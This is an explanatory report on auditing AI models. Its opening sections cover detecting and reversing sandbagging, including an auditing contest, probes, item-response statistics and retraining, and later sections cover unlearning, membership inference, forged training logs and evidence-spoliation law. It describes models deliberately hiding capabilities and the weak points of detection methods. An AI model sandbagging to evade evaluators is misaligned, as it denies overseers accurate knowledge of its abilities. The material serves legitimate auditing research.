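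The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a contest with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic to find out whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. A team of three or four auditors received the weights of all five. They had 160 person-hours to use any method except retraining, then another 80 in which they could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

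| Model | Hid an ability? | Suspicion without retraining | Suspicion with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, they named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the percentages are probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers.

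Most of the auditors' early mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The model Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors already had the unpadded version as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look larger, so they expected more from it and its errors seemed deliberate. Changing the prompt raised honest models' scores about as much as sandbagging models' scores, sometimes even when the prompt had nothing to do with the task.

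In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors did better with probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar on many of the tests, but harmless speech patterns in other models also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also cites evidence that probe results vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

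The auditors' most effective method was to train a model repeatedly on one worked example of a test task, then test it again. This exposed Cedar, but they ran out of time to try it on the hacking task where Oak hid its ability. A later trial of the method raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. If a model hid only one ability, the example had to come from a task that tested that ability, because training on other tasks did not reliably expose the model.

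Training also improves a model's actual ability, so the gain in its score can overstate how much it was hiding. Oak gained 35 points but had been hiding only about 13. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test, though neither was hiding anything.

A regulator can use the score after retraining to decide what safeguards a model requires, even if it doesn't know whether the model was sandbagging. But to accuse the developer of concealment, the regulator must rule out the possibility that the model simply learned the task during retraining, and the contest produced no reliable way to do that. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, and regard detection as a problem for further research. The contest was also too small to give dependable error rates, since it had only one team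 of auditors and ten models, including the practice round.

Later studies have improved elicitation more than detection. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined worked examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This reliably restored hidden ability in mathematics, science and programming, even when the supervisor was too weak to check the answers fully. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use.

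In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored ability in three small models without retraining them, by changing their internal state while they ran. A change at a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy, but it failed at every layer on models that had received a fourth kind of preparation. To work out what to change, they compared each model answering 40 questions honestly with the same model hiding the answers, and an auditor who can already get honest answers has less need of the method.

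An auditor with only black-box access can look for odd patterns in the answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a technique from human examinations. They used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each question was, on the assumption that a model of ability θ passes a question with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

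where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model that passes hard questions and fails easy ones has an improbable record, and the test flags it. "Ability" in this experiment meant refusing harmful requests, so the sandbagging made models look safer, not less skilled.

The test was set to flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% to 97% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some of the questions, but only 35% of cases in which the model changed its behaviour on all of them. When the test also compared a model's scores with its own earlier scores, it caught 94% to 97% of cases in every condition. However, these models were following instructions in their prompts, and models that a developer had trained to sandbag might be harder to catch.

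A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if concealment is rare. If 5 in every 100 models hide capabilities and the test catches 90% of them, it will flag four or five of those models along with nine or ten that hide nothing. About two-thirds of the flags will therefore be false alarms. A flag gives an auditor good reason to ask for deeper access, but weak grounds for penalizing the developer.

Two simpler ways to detect deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, have worked badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a test that neuropsychologists use to identify people who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 two-choice questions should get about 50 right. Luck would produce a score of 35 or less less than once in 500 attempts, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small models told to underperform did not show this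 pattern, because they favoured certain answer positions. The second method is to ask the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to two ordinary Llama models, and the larger one falsely incriminated itself on three and the smaller on six.

### Removed or only suppressed

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may try to remove it, which is what a regulator would want. But a model that only suppresses the ability can score as low as one that has lost it, and a little retraining may bring the suppressed ability back. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so they barred from their contest any honest model whose score on a test fell by more than five points during preparation.

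Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before publishing its weights in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed these skills growing during training and traced them to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It left both out of the version it released. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, while a separate version that Moonshot trained with both included solved 90.5%. Constantin gives Kimi K3's score as 33.3%.

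Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it is more informative than a single low score because it isolates the effect of the cuts. The effect was modest, since the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot also designed and ran the test itself. The score would be 81% whether the model had never learned the missing skills or had learned them but did not use them on the test. The evidence that it never learned them is Moonshot's account of what it left out of the training, which an outsider could confirm only with access to the training data.

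A relearning test gets evidence from the weights instead. The auditor trains the model a little further and measures how much of the ability returns. The auditor should compare the result with that of a model that never learned the material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless further training should ideally not bring the material back in such a model. If it does in the audited model, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

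Common unlearning methods do poorly on these tests. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on a set of facts to zero, then retrained the model on a tenth of them. In the worst case, it then correctly answered more than 60% of the questions about the other facts. The retraining data did not contain those other facts, so they had most likely stayed in the weights.

A model can quickly relearn information it was trained to forget. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods brought accuracy below 40% on questions where guessing would give 35%. One pass of training on similar but different material raised it above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%. *BLUR* (2025) found that even training on text barely related to the forgotten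 subject restored some of the knowledge, and closely related text restored more.

Models never trained on dangerous material resist later retraining much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered such material out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and its models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). This is some of the best evidence that developers can remove an ability, but it applies only partly to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot made its cuts to an existing model, at later stages of training.

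Anyone can now retrain the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure how fast its hacking score rises. The result would be hard to interpret, because a model that is already good at programming might learn to exploit software quickly even if it had no earlier hacking skill to recover. To distinguish recovery from new learning, the auditor would need a reference model trained from the start without hacking material, and few auditors could afford to train one this large.

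Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for comparing models after partial relearning. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared unlearning methods for image classifiers with proper retraining. The method that came closest to retraining on standard accuracy scores had one of the largest gaps from it after partial relearning.

### The version tested and the version released

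A capability audit examines one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. When the audit happens before release, as under the United States' voluntary framework for early government access, the developer may keep training the model afterwards. If the model becomes more capable, the auditor's lower bound on its capabilities may be far below what the released version can do.

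The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed by 9.5 points on the same test. If an auditor had tested the version with the cuts and the public had received the one without them, the audit would have understated the danger, and its results would not have revealed the mistake. In the opposite case, the audit would have overstated the danger. An audit report therefore needs to identify the exact checkpoint tested and any filters and instructions that were active during the test.

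Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version of a model on its leaderboard was the one available through the developer's API. LMArena's 2025 policy requires companies that serve another developer's model to keep it unchanged while it is on the leaderboard, but does not require this of developers that serve their own models.

Publishing the weights closes much of this gap. Government agencies tested Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download, on a simulated attack against a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The downloaded weights will have the same abilities, though someone may retrain them later.

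With a closed model, the auditor can save answers from the audit and compare them with the public service's answers after release, using substitution tests like those described earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 16 services and 500 questions each, and identified 13 of the 14 distinct models among them. They caution that matching answers show only that the behaviour has continued, and that the weights may have changed.

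They also found that about ten well-chosen questions could estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the usual cost, so an auditor could repeat such a test with every update. Elicitation by retraining is harder to repeat, because an auditor who had the weights before release but has only black-box access afterwards cannot retrain the public version. The auditor must also trust the developer's claim that the public version is the model they audited.

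## Can an auditor tell what a model was trained on after it has been retrained?

An auditor with complete and honest training records could look up which data a developer used. Without them, the auditor has to infer this from the finished model, and retraining may have weakened the traces the data left. The main methods are to get the model to reproduce a text, to check whether it predicts a text or a collection of texts unusually well, and to look for marks that the data's owner planted in it before training.

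### Getting the model to reproduce a text

The auditor gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. If the weights are public, the auditor can skip the writing and calculate the probability directly, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) did for 200 books. The model assigns a probability to each token of the real continuation, and multiplying them gives the chance of an exact copy:

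*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For a 50-token passage, *p* is 36% if the model gives every token a probability of 98%, but about 0.5% if it gives each one 90%. Calculating *p* requires grey-box access. An auditor with only black-box access has to collect answers and compare them with the book.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts an extraction as successful only when the output is long enough and close enough to the book that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. This rule misses some real cases in order to exclude chance resemblances. It has no measured false-positive rate and relies instead on the argument that nobody writes several paragraphs of someone else's novel by accident.

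A model's failure to reproduce a text is much weaker evidence about its training data than success would be, partly because tests for exact copies miss many near-exact ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage with a measured probability of zero for an exact copy and 86% for a copy with up to five small edits. Memorisation also varies between books. The models in that study had memorised much of *The Great Gatsby* but hardly any of *Orlando*.

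A recognisable character in a model's images is weaker evidence of copying than a long run of matching words in its text. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model that produced SpongeBob even though its developers had restricted the training data to openly licensed images, none of which showed SpongeBob.

### Testing a single document

Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training data. The basic score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the document's tokens, which tends to be higher for text the model was trained on. It is also higher for predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, so the better tests subtract the score that the document gets from a reference model that was not trained on it. The auditor classifies the document as training data if the difference exceeds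 a chosen threshold.

Researchers usually report a method's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training document higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched the seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best methods averaged 0.68. One of them just compares the model's score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. All of them required at least grey-box access.

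The most informative test is a controlled experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, after adding documents to the training data. To choose these documents, they matched candidates into 7,814 pairs by type, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. The Allen Institute for AI had already released its own run of the same stage, with the same data in the same order, so the model from that run served as a reference that differed only in the inserted documents.

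In the main group of 4,832 pairs, the model saw each inserted document once. This made the document's tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that the test could rarely identify an individual document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it detected 3.8% of the inserted ones. Using a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 52% for short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only to 5.5% for scientific papers. Without a reference model, no method detected more than 1.6% overall.

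At these rates, most flags would be wrong unless training documents were common among those tested. If 5% of the documents had been in the training data, only 17% of the flags would be correct. The test worked much better on repeated documents, catching 41% of papers the model had been trained on four times and 79% of those it had been trained on eight times.

### Why the false-positive rate needs unseen data

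Banaei and colleagues knew their error rates because they controlled the training. An outsider can't retrain a commercial model without the disputed text to see what result the test would give. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that without that comparison, the test is unsound as proof.

The usual substitute is text that the model cannot have seen, often because it came out after training ended. But newer text mentions newer events, so the test may be detecting the text's age rather than whether the model trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately introduced such mismatches, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. An author's unpublished drafts are a closer match but still imperfect, because once the final version is public, other people may quote or summarise it, and the model may learn from them without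 seeing the original.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that even well-matched texts can give the wrong false-positive rate for a particular text, which depends on how often models that never saw it would still predict it well. Suppose that half of all models that never saw a certain poem would happen to predict it well. The true false-positive rate for that poem is 50%, but if the audited model predicts none of the auditor's other unseen poems well, the auditor will estimate the rate at zero.

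### Testing a collection

Dataset inference applies membership tests to a whole collection of texts, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes a version in which the auditor needs the suspect texts and a comparable set that the model has definitely not seen. The auditor calculates several membership scores for each text and uses half the texts to learn how best to combine the scores. A statistical test on the other half then checks whether the suspect texts score higher than the unseen ones. The usual threshold for a positive is a *p*-value below 0.1, so even a valid test would flag up to one in ten innocent developers.

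With good comparison data, a small collection of documents can be enough to detect training. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting the training, at a 5% false-positive rate, when they used their ideal reference model. An auditor would not have that model, but could do almost as well by training one with a published recipe. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs with such a model, trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the training stage.

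They also showed that the method can fail badly when the comparison data comes from another source. When they compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. Training on other papers had raised the scores of all scientific papers, including unseen ones, by more than being in the training data raised a paper's own score. Adding more documents doesn't help, because the mismatch affects them all.

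Dataset inference needs unseen text for comparison, but few authors set aside unpublished work that closely matches what they publish. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that a claimant could also supply mismatched texts to produce a false accusation, and proposes that a neutral arbiter generate the comparison texts with a language model instead. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried synthetic comparison texts on collections of 2,000 documents, the method was right in 12 of 32 trials, compared with 28 for ordinary dataset inference with real unseen text. Across all their experiments, which covered three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 results were correct.

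Most of these methods need token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes one that uses only the model's answers, but it is unreliable if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect texts.

### Marks planted before training

A data owner can avoid the need for matched texts by planting a random mark before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers. After training, the auditor checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with the alternatives, and counts a positive if the real one ranks among the best *k*. If there were *N* possible marks, the false-positive rate is at most

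*k*/*N*.

Suppose a publisher puts a number drawn at random from a billion possibilities into an article, and the number ranks in a model's top 1,000. If the model was not trained on the article, the chance of this is one in a million, because the draw has no connection with the model's ranking and only 1,000 of the billion numbers can be in the top 1,000. The unused numbers serve as the unseen data, and they match the real one perfectly because chance alone decided which number was used. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

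The guarantee holds only if the owner drew the mark at random before the developer collected the data. Otherwise, an owner could frame an innocent developer by finding a number the model already predicts well and claiming to have planted it. The owner therefore needs a dated record of the draw.

Researchers have tried several kinds of mark:

- Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, blended visual patterns into photographs and checked whether adding the pattern to other pictures changed the model's label probabilities. Detection was 97% accurate on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 89% on Google's commercial service Vertex AI.
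- *STAMP Your Content* (2025) has the owner make several watermarked rewordings of a text, publish one and keep the others private. The tests included only one copy of each text in 6.7 billion tokens of training data, and produced no false positives on the models tried.
- *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words in a text. In a model fine-tuned on the marked texts, six of them and six unseen ones were enough for an average *p*-value below 0.05.

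Marks help only owners who added them before a developer trained on their work. A novel published in 1995, for example, contains no random number to test for.

### What later training does to the evidence

Before releasing a model, developers usually post-train it to follow instructions and give better answers. Banaei and colleagues applied the full official post-training recipe to both their model and the reference model. The table shows how this affected the evidence from documents their model had seen once.

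| Stage completed | Average effect remaining | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the inserted documents | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Training on preferred answers | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

Most of the average effect survived ordinary post-training, so an auditor can still test whether a model was trained on a collection of documents. Post-training changed which documents showed the effect, and detection worsened most for the cases that had been easiest. For Stack Exchange posts, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

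Further training on large amounts of general text erases more. The trace of a document was strongest just after the model saw it. It fell to about 39% of that peak after 4,000 to 6,000 further weight updates of about two million tokens each, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

A planted mark can also survive post-training. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) added 1,000 documents about an invented dish called Heritage Pie to the training data of a model with seven billion weights. The model's preference for the invented facts was more than five standard deviations from what chance would produce, and it stayed largely intact after instruction tuning. But 1,000 documents is a lot for the experiment's 100-million-token dataset, and few data owners could supply as large a share of a commercial model's training data.

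Unlearning threatens the evidence more directly because it targets particular data. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) judges eleven unlearning methods on whether they remove the data's influence, preserve the model's other knowledge, avoid revealing to outsiders which data they removed, and give the developer some evidence of the removal. None met all four criteria. Four of the methods let an outsider tell from the model's answers which data the developer had removed, and three more partly did. Removal that leaves such signs can therefore be evidence that the model was once trained on the data.

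A developer could remove the signs of training data well enough to pass a black-box audit while still running the original weights. In Tiwary and colleagues' system, outsiders could detect no more trace of the data than in a model retrained without it, even though the original model, which had learned the data, still drafted the answers.

The developer can measure the change more directly, because it has both versions of the model. The statistic in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* is the average over a text's tokens of

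log *p*(old model) − log *p*(new model).

A large gap for the removed data and a small one for everything else shows that the unlearning affected the intended data and little else. An outside auditor could check this only if the developer had kept the old model. A model can also be trained for this test. Tiwary and colleagues retrain the model to widen the gap itself, so a large gap shows that the model now gives the removed text a low probability, but not that it has lost everything it learned from the text.

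Developers have good reasons to reduce what their models reproduce. People can ask a company to delete their personal data under European privacy law, and authors object when a chatbot recites their books. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* argues that users care mainly about what a model produces, not whose data it was trained on. If a model cannot continue a novel, the developer may never have used the novel, or may have used it and later trained the model not to recite it. Such retraining may not be wrong, but it means that the model's failure to continue the novel is no evidence that the developer didn't use it. The relearning tests described earlier can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but the auditor needs white-box access to run them.

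### Whether one model came from another

Provenance disputes can also be about whether a company built its model from a rival's. A close match between the two models' weights or behaviour is hard to interpret on its own. As with membership inference, the auditor needs a baseline, in this case how often independently trained models with a similar design match as closely.

The post-training results suggest that a model derived from another by fine-tuning can inherit traces of its training data, since both the effect of individual documents and the Heritage Pie facts survived fine-tuning. If the original developer had planted a random mark in private data, finding it in a rival's model would be strong evidence of a connection. Traces of public data would be much weaker evidence, since both developers could have downloaded the same web pages. Heavy further training could also fade the traces,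 as it did with the documents that Banaei and colleagues' model saw early on.

Distillation is harder to prove from weights. The developer collects answers from another company's model and trains its own model on them, so the two sets of weights need not resemble each other. Similar answers could come from distillation, from shared training data or from web pages that quote the first model. The clearest evidence would be records of who queried the first model and what data the second was trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating behavioural tests of a model's origin as suggestive and proofs generated during training as evidence.

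### Whether different data could produce the same weights

A more basic objection is that a model's weights may not determine its training data at all. At each step of training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates how each would change the weights to improve the model's answers. It then applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where the gradient is the change that an example calls for and η sets the size of the step. Different batches can have the same average, just as 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7.

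Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call two datasets forgeable if training on one can reproduce the weights obtained from the other, apart from tiny errors. A developer could then produce a training log that omits a disputed document but leads to almost the same weights, and claim to have unlearned the document without changing the model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a developer could use the same kind of log to counter an accusation of having trained on the document. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify unlearning only by examining the process, because the final weights are consistent with training either with or without the document.

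Forging a log that passes a careful check is harder. An auditor with the log can repeat a training step and measure how far the result is from the recorded weights. Even with a genuine log, the two will rarely match exactly, because computer chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared this noise with the errors from known forging methods. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the noise at standard precision and about 100 times the noise at bfloat16, a less precise number format.

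Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was easier to hide. At bfloat16 precision, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the noise, though it varied widely between examples and stages of training. Setting the threshold for rejecting a log is also hard. Repeating an honest run on a different chip could produce 100 times as much noise as repeating it on the original chip, so an auditor with a strict threshold might reject a true log.

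Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why good forgeries should be rare. If ε is the error the auditor tolerates and *d* is the number of values describing each example, the set of examples that could replace a given one shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2),

where *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the set by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Examples in so small a set are likely to look odd, which gives the auditor another way to spot them. But the result mainly concerns how likely a suitable example is to turn up by chance, and a forger can search for one.

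Neither study shows what would happen with a large model. The largest that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as the small OLMo model. Some features of large-scale training would help a forger. Each OLMo update was averaged over 512 chunks of text, so a short document made up only a five-hundredth of one batch, close to the easiest case for a forger in the experiments. Checking would also take a lot of computation, because the institute saved the weights only about once every 1,000 updates. An auditor could not compare a single step with the record and would have to repeat the whole interval.

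A training log would be harder to forge if the developer had more text to hide. A long book fills many chunks, and the forger would have to replace every one, along with any duplicate copies. For a collection of thousands of books, the forger would have to alter many training steps without letting the errors add up. It seems plausible that the developer of a large model could forge a log to deny using one short document, but much less plausible that it could do so for a whole library.

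A developer's ability to forge a training log also doesn't invalidate statistical evidence of what the model was trained on. Suppose a publisher puts a random number in an article, the model ranks that number first among a billion alternatives, and the developer produces a log that omits the article. Retraining from the log may produce the right weights, but the developer would still have to show that the number reached the model by another route, such as a copy of the article on another website.

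### When the auditor needs records

A model's outputs can therefore support a claim that the developer used certain data. The news publisher with random numbers in its articles has the best case, and an author whose book the model reproduces at length has a good one. The owner of a large collection may also succeed, but only with closely matched texts that were not used in training and, ideally, a good reference model. An author whose short story appeared once in the training data will usually be unable to support such a claim.

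Outputs are much worse at showing that a developer did *not* use something. A model that was never trained on a novel may give the same answers as one that was trained on it and then retrained to suppress it, so an honest developer cannot prove its innocence by having its model answer more questions. Auditors can also learn little from outputs about when the developer used the data, which version of the model learned it or where the copy came from. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for such claims, with statistical tests as a supplement.

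The records would have to include the training data, the order in which the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved during training. The developer would also have to make these records during training, because a developer that writes its log after an accusation knows which document to leave out.

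## What does the law do when a party destroys or alters evidence?

In *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 King's Bench case, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. While pretending to weigh it, the apprentice took out the stones, and he handed back the empty socket when the boy refused an offer of three halfpence. The boy sued, but without the stones he could not prove what they were worth. Members of the trade testified about the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to assume that the missing jewel was that good unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise, and the jury awarded the boy the value of the finest jewel.

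The goldsmith could have escaped the assumption by producing the jewel. The boy, for his part, could not claim the price of a stone too big for the socket. Courts now call this kind of assumption an adverse inference. They conclude that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who failed to keep it. American courts also ask whether the party had a duty to preserve the evidence, whether the evidence is really gone, how blameworthy the party was, and whether the loss harmed the other side's case (called prejudice). A company that deletes an old model years before anyone complains about it has usually breached no duty, so courts don't reach the other questions.

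### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve evidence can begin well before anyone files a lawsuit. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Judge Scheindlin (2003) said it begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, accused the bank UBS of sex discrimination. She filed a charge in August 2001 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, and sued in February 2002. Scheindlin found that the duty had begun in April 2001. By then colleagues were labelling emails about Zubulake as confidential legal communications although no lawyer had received them, and her supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been "in the back of my head". One or two employees' worries would not generally create a duty for the whole firm, but here almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake had recognized that she might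 sue.

Once the duty begins, a company must suspend its routine deletion of records and issue a litigation hold, which tells staff to keep whatever is relevant to the dispute. The company must keep unique, relevant evidence, especially from the "key players", but not every email and backup tape. Scheindlin thought that requiring companies to keep everything would cripple large ones, which are almost always in litigation. She suggested that a company could comply by taking a mirror image of its computer system on the day the duty begins and filing later documents separately. Saving a snapshot of an AI model would serve the same purpose.

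The duty to preserve evidence can also bind people who do not own it. In 1994 Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's car into a utility pole, and the airbag did not deploy. His lawyer hired experts to examine the wreck, and one warned that "General Motors needs to see the car." Nobody told General Motors for almost three years. By then an insurance company had sold the car to a repair firm, which had repaired and resold it.

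Judge Niemeyer (2001) held in *Silvestri v. General Motors Corporation* that someone who cannot preserve evidence must at least warn the other side that it exists or may disappear. A firm that rents its AI model from a developer cannot save the weights, but it may likewise have to warn an opponent that the next update could replace them.

General Motors found the car in Quebec. The airbag's electronic module showed no defect, but Silvestri's expert questioned whether it was the module from the crash. General Motors could no longer measure how far the front had crumpled, and it needed that measurement to work out the speed and direction of the impact. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of Silvestri's case, even though the failure to preserve the car might have been merely negligent. One judge dissented on the penalty because General Motors' expert had said he had enough information to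 form an opinion.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

Since December 2015, a separate federal rule has governed the loss of electronically stored information. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure creates no duty to preserve, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains, and relies on the common-law duty that Scheindlin and Niemeyer described. A judge applies it in order:

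1. The party should have preserved the information because it anticipated litigation or was already involved in it. The rule does not cover anything lost before that.
2. The party lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. According to JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*, the committee that drafted the rule made clear that reasonable steps need not be perfect.
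3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through additional discovery, the process by which the parties obtain evidence from each other and from third parties.
4. If the loss has prejudiced another party, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. If the party acted with "intent to deprive" another party of the information's use in the litigation, the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

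The measures in the fourth step can still hurt the party's case. Sidley's *Convergent Distributors of Texas LLC v. Alexander Capital LP* gives examples from the drafters' notes. The judge can bar the party from presenting certain evidence, let both sides tell the jury about the loss, or instruct the jury on how to weigh what it hears.

The biggest change in 2015 was the intent requirement. In *Residential Funding* (2002), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont had allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through negligence. The drafters rejected that approach for electronic evidence. They reasoned that someone who deliberately destroys a record probably feared what was in it, whereas a careless person may lose helpful and harmful records alike. They also wanted to end disagreements between federal appeals courts. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an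 article on the change, judges can no longer avoid the rule by relying on state law or their own inherent powers.

The same appeals court, the Second Circuit, confirmed the change in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Richard Hoffer said that police in Yonkers, New York, had used a taser on him twice while he lay helpless. A video of the second use survived, but an officer testified that the video of the first "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend said she had heard another officer, holding a USB drive, say that it showed "everything that we did and nothing that he did". The trial judge refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction, because the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deprive Hoffer of the video, or even that it had ever existed. The appeals court agreed, but held that a party need only show that intent was more likely than not, and that a judge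 may infer it from circumstances.

The old test still applies to evidence that is not electronic. A U.S. District Court applied it to defendants who had destroyed handwritten records of cannabis sales every day until May 2025. If they had kept the records in a spreadsheet, their opponents would have had to prove that they intended to deprive them of the evidence. That distinction seems hard to justify, since a careless person can lose either a notebook or a file without meaning to.

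State courts can set their own thresholds. The New York Appellate Digest's *THE INCIDENT IN WHICH PLAINTIFF WAS INJURED BY BROKEN GLASS* (2026) describes a case in which someone negligently erased a video of an accident. The plaintiff said the glass in a door broke when he pulled on it. A security company employee who had seen the video said the plaintiff punched the glass. The appeals court ruled that the plaintiff was entitled to an adverse inference instruction, but that banning all testimony about the video was too severe.

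### Matching the penalty to the loss

Delaware's business court allows an adverse inference when a party recklessly loses evidence, a standard between New York's and the federal one. In May 2026 it had to decide how to respond to the loss of messages by executives of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) before a trial over the company's merger with the owner of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Shareholders claimed that Vince McMahon, who controlled WWE, had steered the sale to a friend in return for a continued role and help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct.

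WWE sent five executives litigation holds in June 2022 and January 2023, telling them to stop any automatic deletion of relevant messages. In *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, Judge Laster (2026) found that none of the five had checked their settings on Signal, a messaging app, and that four had set particular chats to delete messages quickly, often within an hour.

Nobody could recover the messages, but a forensic examination of McMahon's phone and tablet showed who had taken part in each chat and whether anyone had changed the settings. Many of the changes coincided with events in the investigation or the merger talks. The executives argued that the lost messages were irrelevant, and that they were few compared with the tens of thousands of documents the companies had produced. Laster replied that nobody could know how many messages were missing, and that people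 who delete selectively are likely to delete the most revealing ones.

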